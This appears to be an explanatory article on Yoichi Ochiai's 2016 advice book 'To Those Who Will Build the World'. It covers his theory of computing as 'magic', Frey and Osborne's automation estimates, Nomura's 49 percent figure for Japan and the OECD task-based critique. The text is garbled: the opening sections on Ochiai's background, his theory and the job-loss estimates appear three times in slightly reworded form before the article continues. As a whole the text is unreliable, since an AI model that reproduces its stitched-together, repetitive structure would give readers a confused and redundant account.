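# Yoichi Ochiai's "To Those Who Will Build the World" (2016)

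## Ochiai and the Japanese debate on automation before the book

*To Those Who Will Build the World* (これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ) is a book of advice for young readers by Yoichi Ochiai, a Japanese media artist and computer scientist. The Tokyo publisher Shogakukan published it in 2016. Ochiai discusses how to live and work among computers, and divides people into those who use technology to cast magic and those on whom it is cast. He took the word "magic" from a more theoretical book he had published the year before. Worry about automation was common at the time. Since December 2015, the Japanese press had been reporting an estimate that machines could, in principle, do the jobs of about half the country's workers.

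### Ochiai in early 2016

Ochiai, born in September 1987, was 28. He had studied media art at the University of Tsukuba and finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo early, in 2015, with a thesis on making graphics from sound fields. That year he returned to Tsukuba as an assistant professor, set up a laboratory there called the Digital Nature Group, and founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to develop ways of controlling sound and light waves. He also exhibited as an artist. Two government schemes for unusual talent had selected him. *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* (2017) ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), his column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, includes a short biography that describes one of them as the communications ministry's project for "strange people" and gives his nickname, the modern-day wizard.

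One project shows where the nickname came from. In *Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds*, Ochiai, Kumagai and colleagues (2015) drew small glowing pictures in empty air. They focused very short laser pulses on a point (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The light there is intense enough to turn air into plasma, an electrically charged gas that glows, so each focus makes one dot of the picture. To place many dots, they used a spatial light modulator, which shapes the beam into a hologram so that it can focus in several places at once, and a galvano mirror, which tilts very fast to move the focus around. They reached 4,000 dots per second with one laser source and 200,000 with another.

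Plasma from pulses this short is safer than plasma from longer, nanosecond pulses, so the team could make images that people could put a hand near. One shows a fairy hovering in front of a finger, and another shows a sprout coming out of a seed. There is no screen, and nothing in the images reveals the laser or the computer that steers it. In Ochiai's practice, "magic" meant roughly that a computer produces a physical effect and the viewer sees only the effect.

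In Kanahara's *"Matter" Creates Communication* (2016), a two-part interview for the advertising company Dentsu (the English version is a machine translation), Ochiai complained that about 90 percent of what people call holograms are not holograms, and joked that he was the hologram police. He wanted to lower the barrier between images and objects rather than make pictures float, and was then working on light that the skin could feel, such as Braille in mid-air.

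### The century of magic

Ochiai set out the theory behind this in *魔法の世紀* (2015), "The Century of Magic", which the publisher Planets released on 27 November. His laboratory's announcement, the Digital Nature Group's *New book is published* (2015), gives the English title as "The age of Enchantment", which arguably describes the book's argument better.

Ochiai begins by calling the twentieth century the century of images, because mass media dominated the way information travelled. Film and television sent the same pictures to everyone, and people shared a reality by watching them. Computers then moved beyond the desk, and here he draws on Mark Weiser, the American computer scientist who wrote "The Computer for the 21st Century" in 1991. Weiser expected people to compute through screens, paper and tablets without consciously thinking about the devices, and Ochiai told Kanahara that this was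 exactly the situation twenty-five years later.

The last step is Ochiai's own. When computers are in everything, people spend their days with things whose workings are hidden from them. In the 2017 column, he puts an equals sign between everything having become a black box and everything having become magical (魔術化). This is what he means by enchantment, and it is why he calls the present century the century of magic.

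Weiser predicted, as Ochiai reports it, that people would stop noticing the machine, whereas enchantment, in Ochiai's sense, means that they don't understand it. A mechanic can drive home without thinking about the engine and still know how it works, while most of her passengers could not explain it. Only those passengers are in a position similar to that of people watching magic. The theory leaves open the practical question of who gets to understand the machines, which Ochiai seems to have connected with schooling early on. The Digital Nature Group's *MEDIA PRESENTATION* (2015) lists a talk of his called "The Century of Magic and Education" in April 2015, seven months before the book came out.

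The final chapter of "The Century of Magic" is titled "Digital Nature" (計算機自然), a phrase Ochiai had coined when he needed a name for his laboratory. He uses it for the stage after ubiquitous computing, when virtual reality, connected objects, AI and the use of people as parts of computing systems have all matured. People can then no longer tell the virtual from the material, or a person from a bot, and they come to regard the mixture as nature. In the column he contrasts this with "calm technology", Weiser's term for computing that stays in the background. He writes that digital nature is a more drastic change, from a world centred on humans to a hybrid of humans and machines. Some of his laboratory's projects are quite literal examples. Besides the laser images, he mentions wood and metal worked so finely that light passes through, and steering people's bodies with visual cues and by controlling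 their muscles.

Ochiai also talked about society in the second part of Kanahara's interview, from 2 February 2016. He said humans were "clearly degenerating", which would probably do no harm as long as computers did not disappear. Machines would read the maps, remember the good restaurants and make meetings unnecessary. He thought ideas had lost their value because anyone could find an endless supply of them on Twitter. The things people made mattered instead, and consultants would have to turn their logic into code or objects. He wanted to write next about aristocracy. He foresaw a society in which wealth collects at the top and ordinary people enjoy virtual reality as a substitute for material things, with one kind of VR for the poor and another for the aristocrats. These were informal remarks and he offered no evidence for them, but he was already thinking that computers would sort people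 into ranks.

### Half of all jobs

Ochiai's readers had a more immediate reason to think about ranks. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. In *同僚は、人工知能* ("Your Colleague Is an AI"), a feature in a Japanese magazine for personnel managers, Irikura (2016) credits that estimate with making ordinary people take the threat of AI personally. Frey and Osborne's method is worth explaining because it became much less widely known than the number.

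Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, the kind one can write down as rules, and make the rest more productive. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had moved the boundary, since a program that finds patterns in large amounts of data does not need the rules in advance. Their model of production is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

where Q is output, C is computer capital, L_S is labour that computers can replace, L_NS is labour that they cannot, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket labour and computers simply add up. An employer can swap one for the other, and as computers get cheaper workers have reason to move into the labour outside the bracket. Frey and Osborne put three kinds of work there: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on reading and persuading other people. They thought computers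 unlikely to take over any of these within a decade or two.

To quantify this, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves, and ended up with 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 they were most confident about and labeled each by hand, 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks given enough data and 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables that represented the three obstacles, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a type of statistical model, on the 70 labeled occupations and used it to give each of the 702 a score f. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converted this score into a probability of automation, with a score of zero meaning even odds. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70 percent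 as high risk, and these accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the hand-marked occupations and checking it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score shows only how well the model reproduced the researchers' own opinion. *The Future of Employment* concedes that one can judge whether that opinion was right only after an occupation has been computerised. Frey and Osborne also did not try to forecast how the mix of jobs would change, and they gave a loose timescale of "maybe a decade or two".

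On 2 December 2015, five days after "The Century of Magic", the Nomura Research Institute released *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015), which estimated, as its title states, that AI and robots could replace 49 percent of Japan's workforce. Nomura, a Tokyo think tank and consultancy, had worked with Frey and Osborne and applied the same kind of algorithm to 601 Japanese occupations, using data from a government-affiliated institute that had surveyed at least thirty people in each. The comparable figures were 47 percent for the United States and 35 percent for Britain. Nomura set its threshold for high risk at 66 percent, slightly below Frey and Osborne's 70, so the two-point gap between Japan and the United States means very little.

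## Ochiai and the Japanese debate on automation before the book

*To Those Who Will Build the World* (これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ) is a book of advice for young readers by Yoichi Ochiai, a Japanese media artist and computer scientist. The Tokyo publisher Shogakukan released it in 2016. Ochiai discusses how to live and work among computers, and divides people into those who cast magic with technology and those on whom others cast it. He took the word "magic" from a more theoretical book he had published the year before. Worry about automation's effect on work was common at the time. Since December 2015, the Japanese press had been repeating an estimate that machines could, in principle, do the jobs of about half the country's workers.

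### Ochiai in early 2016

Ochiai, born in September 1987, was 28. He had studied media art at the University of Tsukuba and finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo early, in 2015, with a thesis on making graphics out of sound fields. That year he returned to Tsukuba as an assistant professor, set up a laboratory called the Digital Nature Group, and founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to develop ways of controlling waves. He also exhibited as an artist. Two government schemes for unusual talent had selected him. The short biography under his *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* (2017) ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, calls one of them the communications ministry's project for "strange people" and mentions his nickname, the modern-day wizard.

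A project from 2015 helps explain why the nickname stuck. In *Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds*, Ochiai, Kumagai and colleagues (2015) drew small glowing pictures in empty air. They focused very short laser pulses on a point (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), where the light was intense enough to turn air into plasma, an electrically charged gas that glows. Each focus makes one dot of the picture. To place many dots, they used a spatial light modulator, which shapes the beam into a hologram so that it can focus in several places at once, and a galvano mirror, which tilts very fast to move the focus. They reached 4,000 dots per second with one laser source and 200,000 with another.

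Plasma from pulses this short is safer than plasma from longer nanosecond pulses, which made it possible to create images people could put a hand near. One of the team's images shows a fairy hovering in front of a finger, and another shows a sprout coming out of a seed. There is no screen, and nothing in the image reveals the laser or the computer that steers it. In Ochiai's practice, "magic" meant roughly that a computer produces a physical effect and the viewer sees only the effect.

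In Kanahara's *"Matter" Creates Communication* (2016), a two-part interview for the advertising company Dentsu (the English version is a machine translation), Ochiai complained that about 90 percent of what people call holograms are not holograms, and joked that he was the hologram police. He cared less about floating pictures than about lowering the barrier between images and objects. He was then working on light that the skin could feel, such as Braille in mid-air.

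### The century of magic

Ochiai set out the theory behind this in *魔法の世紀* (2015), "The Century of Magic", which Planets published on 27 November 2015. His laboratory's announcement, the Digital Nature Group's *New book is published* (2015), gives the English title as "The age of Enchantment", which is arguably a better guide to the book's argument.

Ochiai begins with the twentieth century, which he calls the century of images because mass media dominated the way information travelled. Film and television sent the same pictures to everyone, and people shared a reality by watching them. To describe how computing then moved beyond the desk, he draws on Mark Weiser, the American computer scientist who wrote "The Computer for the 21st Century" in 1991. Weiser expected people to compute through screens, paper and tablets without consciously thinking about the devices. Ochiai told Kanahara that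 this was exactly the situation twenty-five years later.

Ochiai adds the last step himself. When computers are in everything, people spend their days with things whose workings they cannot see. In the 2017 column, he puts an equals sign between everything having become a black box and everything having become magical (魔術化). This is what he means by enchantment, and it is why he calls the present century the century of magic.

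Weiser predicted, as Ochiai reports it, that people would stop noticing the machine, whereas Ochiai's idea of enchantment is about whether they understand it. A mechanic can drive home without thinking about the engine and still know how it works, while most of her passengers could not explain it. Only the passengers resemble people watching magic. The theory therefore leaves open the practical question of who gets to understand the technology, which Ochiai seems to have connected with schooling early on. The Digital Nature Group's *MEDIA PRESENTATION* (2015) lists a talk of his called "The Century of Magic and Education" in April 2015, seven months before the book came out.

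The final chapter of "The Century of Magic" is titled "Digital Nature" (計算機自然), a phrase Ochiai had coined to name his laboratory. He uses it for the stage after ubiquitous computing, when virtual reality, connected objects and AI have all matured. People can then no longer tell the virtual from the material, or a person from a bot, and they come to regard the mixture as nature. In the column he contrasts this with "calm technology", Weiser's term for computing that stays in the background. He writes that digital nature is a more drastic change, from a world centred on humans to a hybrid of humans and machines. As literal examples from his laboratory, he mentions wood and metal that let light through, besides the laser images, and projects that steer people's bodies with visual cues and by controlling their muscles.

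Ochiai also discussed the social effects of computers in the second part of Kanahara's interview, from 2 February 2016. Humans were "clearly degenerating", he said, but this would probably do no harm as long as computers did not disappear. He expected machines to read maps, remember good restaurants and make meetings unnecessary. He thought ideas had lost their value because anyone could find an endless supply of them on Twitter, and that what mattered was what a person made. He wanted to write next about aristocracy. He foresaw a society in which wealth collects at the top and ordinary people enjoy virtual reality as a substitute for material things, with one kind of VR for the poor and another for the aristocrats. He was speaking informally and offered no evidence, but he was already thinking of computers as something that would sort people into ranks.

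### Half of all jobs

Most people's worries were more immediate. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Irikura (2016), in *同僚は、人工知能* ("Your Colleague Is an AI"), a feature for personnel managers, credits that number with making ordinary Japanese people take the threat of AI personally. Frey and Osborne's method is worth explaining because it is much less widely known than the number.

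Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, the kind one can write down as rules, and make the rest more productive. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had moved the boundary, since a program that finds patterns in large amounts of data does not need the rules in advance. Their model of production is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

where Q is output, C is computer capital, L_S is labour that computers can replace, L_NS is labour that they cannot, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket labour and computers simply add up, so an employer can swap one for the other, and as computers get cheaper workers have reason to move into the labour outside the bracket. Frey and Osborne put three kinds of work there: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on reading and persuading other people. They thought computers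 unlikely to take over any of these within a decade or two.

To quantify this, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves, and assessed 702 occupations. With machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 they were most confident about and labelled each by hand as 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables representing the three obstacles, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. A statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, learned from the 70 how these variables related to the labels. It gave each of the 702 occupations a score f and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero means even odds. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these accounted for 47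 percent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the hand-marked occupations and checking it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score shows only that the model reproduced the researchers' own opinion well. *The Future of Employment* concedes that nobody can judge whether that opinion was right until computers have actually taken over an occupation. Frey and Osborne also did not try to forecast how the mix of jobs would change, and they gave only a loose timescale of "maybe a decade or two".

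In *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015), the Nomura Research Institute, a think tank and consultancy, estimated that AI and robots could replace 49 percent of Japan's workforce. It published the estimate, which gave the report its title, on 2 December 2015, five days after "The Century of Magic" came out. Nomura had worked with Frey and Osborne and applied the same kind of algorithm to 601 Japanese occupations, using a survey with at least thirty respondents in each. It compared the result with 47 percent for the United States and 35 percent for Britain. Nomura's threshold for high risk was 66 percent, slightly lower than Frey and Osborne's 70, so the two-point gap between Japan and the United States means very little. David (2015), in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan*, made a separate estimate of about 55 percent with a similar method.

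Tomota Terada, one of Nomura's researchers, told Irikura that the figure was so high because general office clerks scored as replaceable and Japan has an enormous number of them.

Nomura also printed two lists of a hundred jobs each. The list of replaceable jobs included bank tellers, taxi drivers, supermarket staff and accounts clerks. The list of jobs considered harder to replace included surgeons, primary school teachers, bartenders and many creative workers, from graphic designers and copywriters to composers and manga artists. Those creative jobs look less obviously safe given the employment data of 2025 and 2026. Education alone did not make a job safe, since patent attorneys and certified accountants also came out as easy to replace, as Terada pointed out.

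The institute said from the start that its estimate covered only technical possibility. It left out the supply of and demand for labour, and ignored jobs that a computer could do only in part. "This is only a hypothetical technical calculation," its researcher Yumi Wakao told the reporter for VICE's *Robots could take over nearly 50 percent of jobs in Japan*. These caveats were often lost as the figure spread. By the end of 2016, Ueda treated the 49 percent as common knowledge in *人工知能の進化がもたらす「おそ松さん」の価値観と生き方*. He also repeated the economist Tomohiro Inoue's forecast that only one person in ten would have work once general-purpose AI had spread, dating it to 2030 in one place and 2045 in another. His model for life afterwards was *Osomatsu-san*, a hit anime about six grown-up brothers with no jobs.

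### Occupations and tasks

Most of the criticism of Frey and Osborne was about their decision to rate whole occupations. An occupation involves many tasks, some much harder to automate than others, and two people with the same job title can do quite different work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) gives good examples. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of those clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave shop salespeople a 92 percent chance, but only 4 percent can do their job without either.

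Arntz and colleagues therefore scored individual workers. They used an international survey in which people report what they do at work, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores in the United States, and used that relationship to give each worker a new score. Only 9 percent of American workers scored above the 70 percent threshold. The average for 21 countries was also 9 percent, with South Korea at 6 percent and Austria at 12. In Germany, the new figure was 12 percent, compared with the 59 percent other economists had found by applying the occupational scores directly.

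The fall from 47 to 9 percent is a slightly weaker refutation than it seems. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so both results depend on the same hand-made ratings. Their method also moves extreme scores towards the middle, and a job whose score falls from 90 to 65 percent is no longer counted as high risk, even though it isn't safe. I think these problems weaken the 9 percent figure more than they weaken the objection that jobs are bundles of tasks.

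## Ochiai and the Japanese debate on automation before the book

*To Those Who Will Build the World* (これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ), by the Japanese media artist and computer scientist Yoichi Ochiai, advises young readers on how to live and work among computers. The Tokyo publisher Shogakukan released it in 2016. Ochiai divides people into those who cast magic with technology and those on whom others cast it. He took the word "magic" from a more theoretical book he had published the year before. Worry about automation was common at the time. Since December 2015, the Japanese press had been repeating an estimate that machines could, in principle, do the jobs of about half the country's workers.

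### Ochiai in early 2016

Ochiai, born in September 1987, was 28. He had studied media art at the University of Tsukuba and finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo early, in 2015, with a thesis on making graphics out of sound fields. That year he returned to Tsukuba as an assistant professor, set up a laboratory there called the Digital Nature Group, and founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to develop ways of controlling waves. He also exhibited as an artist. Two government schemes for unusual talent had selected him. The short biography under his *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* (2017) ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, calls one of them the communications ministry's project for "strange people". It also mentions his nickname, the modern-day wizard.

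*Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds* (Ochiai, Kumagai and colleagues, 2015) gives an idea of why the nickname stuck. The team drew small glowing pictures in midair by focusing very short laser pulses on a point (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The light at the focus is intense enough to turn air into glowing plasma, an electrically charged gas, and each focus makes one dot of the picture. To place many dots, they used a spatial light modulator, which shapes the beam into a hologram so that it can focus in several places at once, and a galvano mirror, which tilts very fast to move the focus. They reached 4,000 dots per second with one laser source and 200,000 with another.

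Plasma from pulses this short is safer than plasma from longer, nanosecond pulses, which made it possible to create pictures people could put a hand near. One of the team's images shows a fairy hovering in front of a finger, and another shows a sprout coming out of a seed. There is no screen, and the laser and the computer that steers it can't be seen in the picture. In Ochiai's practice, "magic" meant roughly a physical effect produced by a computer, where the viewer sees only the effect.

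Ochiai complained in Kanahara's *"Matter" Creates Communication* (2016) that about 90 percent of what people call holograms are not holograms, and joked that he was the hologram police. The piece is a two-part interview for the advertising company Dentsu, and its English version is a machine translation. He cared less about floating pictures than about lowering the barrier between images and objects. At the time, he was working on light that the skin could feel, such as Braille in mid-air.

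### The century of magic

Ochiai set out the theory behind this in *魔法の世紀* ("The Century of Magic"), which Planets published on 27 November 2015. His laboratory's announcement, the Digital Nature Group's *New book is published* (2015), gives the English title as "The age of Enchantment", which arguably conveys the book's argument better.

Ochiai begins with the twentieth century, which he calls the century of images because mass media dominated how information travelled. Film and television sent the same pictures to everyone, and people shared a reality by watching them. He then turns to computers moving beyond the desk, drawing on Mark Weiser, the American computer scientist who wrote "The Computer for the 21st Century" in 1991. Weiser expected people to compute through screens, paper and tablets without consciously thinking about the devices, and Ochiai told Kanahara that this was exactly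 the situation twenty-five years later.

Ochiai himself adds the last step, which is that when computers are in everything, people spend their days with things whose workings they cannot see. In the 2017 column he puts an equals sign between everything becoming a black box and everything becoming magical (魔術化). This is what he means by enchantment, and why he calls the present century the century of magic.

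Weiser's prediction, as Ochiai reports it, is that people will stop noticing the machine, whereas enchantment means that they do not understand it. A mechanic can drive home without thinking about the engine and still know how it works, while most of her passengers could not explain it. Only the passengers are in a position similar to that of people watching magic. The theory leaves open the practical question of who gets to understand the technology, and Ochiai seems to have connected this question with schooling early on. The Digital Nature Group's *MEDIA PRESENTATION* (2015) lists a talk of his called "The Century of Magic and Education" in April 2015, seven months before the book came out.

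The final chapter of "The Century of Magic" is titled "Digital Nature" (計算機自然), a phrase Ochiai had coined when naming his laboratory. He uses it for the stage after ubiquitous computing, when virtual reality, connected objects and AI have all matured. People can then no longer tell the virtual from the material, or a person from a bot, and they come to regard the mixture as nature. In the column he contrasts this with "calm technology", Weiser's term for computing that stays in the background. He writes that digital nature is a more drastic change, from a world centred on humans to a hybrid of humans and machines. Some of his laboratory's projects are quite literal examples. Besides the laser images, he mentions wood and metal that let light through, and steering people's bodies with visual cues and by controlling their muscles.

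Ochiai also discussed society in the second part of Kanahara's interview, from 2 February 2016. He said humans were "clearly degenerating", but that this would probably do no harm as long as computers did not disappear. Machines would read the maps, remember the good restaurants and make meetings unnecessary. He thought ideas had lost their value because anyone could find an endless supply of them on Twitter, and that what counted was what a person made. He wanted to write next about aristocracy. He foresaw a society in which wealth collects at the top and ordinary people enjoy virtual reality as a substitute for material things, with one kind of VR for the poor and another for the aristocrats. He was speaking informally and offered no evidence, but he already expected computers to sort people into ranks.

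### Half of all jobs

Most people had more immediate worries. In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) had estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Irikura (2016), in *同僚は、人工知能* ("Your Colleague Is an AI"), a feature for personnel managers, says this estimate led ordinary Japanese to see AI as a threat to them personally. The estimate became much better known than the method Frey and Osborne used to reach it.

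Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, the kind one can write down as rules, and make the rest more productive. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had moved the boundary, since a program that finds patterns in large amounts of data does not need the rules in advance. Their model of production is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

where Q is output, C is computer capital, L_S is labour that computers can replace, L_NS is labour that they cannot, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket labour and computers simply add up, so an employer can swap one for the other, and as computers get cheaper workers have reason to move into the labour outside the bracket. Frey and Osborne put three kinds of work there: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on reading and persuading other people. They thought computers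 unlikely to take over any of these within a decade or two.

To quantify this, Frey and Osborne used data on 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 they felt surest about and labeled each by hand, 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks given enough data and 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, which represented the three obstacles. They trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labeled occupations to predict the label from the nine variables. The model gave each of the 702 occupations a score f and converted it into a probability that the occupation could be automated, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero means even odds. Frey and Osborne called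 anything above 70 percent high risk, and those occupations accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the hand-marked occupations and checking it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But the score only measures how well the model reproduced the researchers' own opinion. *The Future of Employment* concedes that nobody can judge whether that opinion was right until computers have taken over an occupation. Frey and Osborne also did not try to forecast how the mix of jobs would change, and they gave only a loose timescale of "maybe a decade or two".

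On 2 December 2015, five days after "The Century of Magic", the Nomura Research Institute published *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015), which estimated that AI and robots could replace 49 percent of Japan's workforce. Nomura, a think tank and consultancy, had worked with Frey and Osborne and applied the same kind of algorithm to 601 Japanese occupations, using a survey with at least thirty respondents in each. It compared the result with 47 percent for the United States and 35 percent for Britain. Nomura's threshold for high risk was 66 percent and Frey and Osborne's was 70, so the two-point gap between Japan and the United States means very little. David (2015) used a similar method in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan* and made a separate estimate of about 55 percent.

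Tomota Terada, one of Nomura's researchers, told Irikura that the figure was so high because general office clerks scored as replaceable and Japan has a very large number of them.

Nomura also printed two lists of a hundred jobs each. The replaceable list included bank tellers, taxi drivers, supermarket staff and accounts clerks. The other included surgeons, primary school teachers, bartenders and many creative workers, from graphic designers and copywriters to composers and manga artists. Employment data for 2025 and 2026 are needed to judge whether the creative jobs were in fact safe. Education alone did not make a job safe. Terada pointed out that patent attorneys and certified accountants were also rated easy to replace.

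The institute qualified its findings from the first day. It had calculated only what was technically possible, ignoring labour supply and demand and leaving out jobs that a computer could do only in part. "This is only a hypothetical technical calculation," its researcher Yumi Wakao told VICE for *Robots could take over nearly 50 percent of jobs in Japan*. By the end of 2016, Ueda was treating the 49 percent as common knowledge, without these caveats, in *人工知能の進化がもたらす「おそ松さん」の価値観と生き方*. He also repeated the economist Tomohiro Inoue's far more drastic forecast that only one person in ten would have work once general-purpose AI had spread, dating it to 2030 in one place and 2045 in another. His model for life afterwards was *Osomatsu-san*, a hit anime about six adult brothers with no jobs.

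### Occupations and tasks

Most of the criticism of Frey and Osborne was about their decision to rate whole occupations. An occupation consists of many tasks, some much harder to automate than others, and two people with the same job title can spend their days quite differently. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) gave examples in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of those clerks can do their job without any group work or face-to-face dealings. For shop salespeople, the figures were 92 percent and 4 percent.

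Arntz and colleagues therefore scored workers individually. They took an international survey in which people report what they do at work, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores in the United States, and used that relation to give each worker a new score. Only 9 percent of American workers now scored above 70 percent. The average for 21 countries was also 9 percent, with South Korea at 6 percent and Austria at 12. The figure for Germany was also 12 percent, compared with the 59 percent other economists had found by applying the occupational scores directly.

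The fall from 47 to 9 percent refutes Frey and Osborne a little less than it appears to. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so both results depend on the same hand-assigned labels. Their method also moves extreme scores towards the middle, and a job that goes from 90 percent to 65 no longer counts as high-risk, even though it isn't safe. Their argument that jobs are bundles of tasks is more robust than the 9 percent estimate. The paper appeared in June 2016, and people in Japan who had read about their jobs the previous winter had mostly seen the high figures.

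Automation also depended on whether employers would pay for it. Terada told Irikura about a construction company with a building method that needed few workers on site. The method had existed for about ten years, but nobody used it because craftsmen were cheaper. After the 2011 earthquake, many craftsmen left for the north-east, other regions ran short, and the method spread. The labour ministry's *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催）ヒアリング概要*, a summary of a later hearing, reports that Yamamoto, an economist at Keio University, criticised Frey and Osborne for relying on subjective predictions and for ignoring both the price of new technology and the jobs it creates. But he also thought that Japanese employment customs had preserved a good deal of routine work that other countries had already automated, so the change could be abrupt when it came.

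Japan was already short of workers. Its working-age population had been falling since 1995 and stood at 75.92 million in 2015, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In later slides, Nomura therefore reversed the point of its own headline, arguing that automation could make up for the shortage in only 49 percent of the workforce, and that for the rest Japan would have to bring in workers from abroad or accept poorer service.

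## What the 2016 book argues and advises

The first edition has 223 pages. Ochiai's laboratory dates it 28 March 2016, while the National Diet Library's record has April. Japanese libraries class it with works on information and society, although it could equally be classed as careers advice. In the title, Ochiai addresses readers as 仲間たち ("friends" or "companions"). An English-language bookseller's description of the 2020 reissue, *Work Style 5.0*, translates the original title as "To Our Friends Who Create the World of the Future".

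The summary in the library's record describes a world where computers take people's jobs and the knowledge they gained by studying is useless, and it presents the book as a way of thinking for surviving there. Nomura's estimate had already made the worry about jobs familiar, and a student could respond by studying for an occupation on Nomura's safer list. That plan fails if studied knowledge is useless too, and the student then needs a different kind of advice.

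The same record lists the headings of the prologue. The library's record of *働き方5.0* ("Work Style 5.0", 2020) adds three chapter titles. The library catalogues that edition as a retitled and updated version, so Ochiai may have worded the chapter titles differently in 2016. These headings show the order of his argument but little of its reasoning, for which the best guides are his talks and columns from around the same time.

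### Under magic or casting it

In the prologue's title, Ochiai asks whether the reader will become someone who is under magic or someone who casts it. The Japanese for being under magic (魔法をかけられている) describes a continuing state, much like the English "under a spell". Ochiai thought computers had already enchanted most of the world, so a reader who does nothing is presumably under magic already.

Ochiai starts with inequality, under the heading "Inequality reproduced by technology, superhumans, and poverty". Sociologists use "reproduced" (再生産) when parents pass advantages on to their children, so the word suggests a gap that keeps renewing itself rather than a single wave of lay-offs.

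An invented example shows how that could happen. A courier works for an app that assigns her orders and sets her route and pay. The people who run the app can change any of these in an afternoon, and she finds out from her earnings. They also collect data on every trip and use it to improve the app, while she mostly gets better at following instructions. Nobody has lost a job, but after a year the company has learned far more about couriers than the little she has learned about the company.

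The book next covers history, under the heading "Eighty years after the birth of the digital computer, the world is wrapped in 'magic'". Ochiai seems to be counting from Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which set out the theory some years before the first electronic computers were built.

He then discusses the "merits and faults" (功罪) of enchantment, so he is not simply warning readers against it. He had also been fairly relaxed about people's dependence on computers when he spoke to Kanahara. A driver who can't read a map can still get home with a computer's help. Judging by the first heading, the problem seems to be who benefits from that dependence.

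The choice in the prologue doesn't distinguish between understanding a system and controlling it. If the courier learns to program and works out exactly how the app ranks her, she may pick better orders, but she can't change the formula. The company's owner can have it changed without being able to read code, so it is hard to say whether the courier or the owner is under magic.

Ochiai told Kanahara that what counted was what a person made, which is a partial answer. On this view, understanding is only a start, and casting magic means building something. That helps the courier if she can build her own app and persuade restaurants and customers to use it, which takes money and many other people. Ochiai had a university laboratory and a company, but most of his young readers had neither.

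No one can cast all the magic they live with, either. The engineer who writes the courier's app probably couldn't explain how a factory makes the chip in her own phone. The division makes more sense applied to one field at a time, by asking whether there is anything you can make that others can only use.

### Living as a robot

The first chapter of the 2020 edition is titled "Will people eventually live as robots?" (人はやがてロボットとして生きる？). The title raises the possibility that people will keep their work but do it the way a robot would, whereas most discussion in 2016 was about robots doing people's work.

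One technical route to this is human computation, which Ochiai lists in his 2017 column among the technologies leading to digital nature. A program breaks a large task into small steps and does the steps it can. It sends the rest to people, for example to label a photograph or read a smudged word, and combines their answers with its own results. The worker does not need to know what the whole task is for. In programming terms, she acts as a subroutine, a piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output.

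A forecast of job losses would miss workers who fill the gaps between a machine's steps, since they are still employed. Nomura had left out jobs that a computer could do only in part, which are the jobs where people are most likely to end up in this role. Whether that is a bad life depends on factors such as pay, hours and whether the worker can refuse a task, which the comparison with robots leaves out. Few people would call a pilot a robot, though she follows checklists and instructions from the ground for much of the day.

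### Why the same education stops paying

The second chapter is about the "character of the times" (時代性) that readers must know "to fight in the present". Ochiai also described the times in a talk at a Fujitsu event in 2018, two years after the book, so the talk is comparable to the chapter but not a substitute for it.

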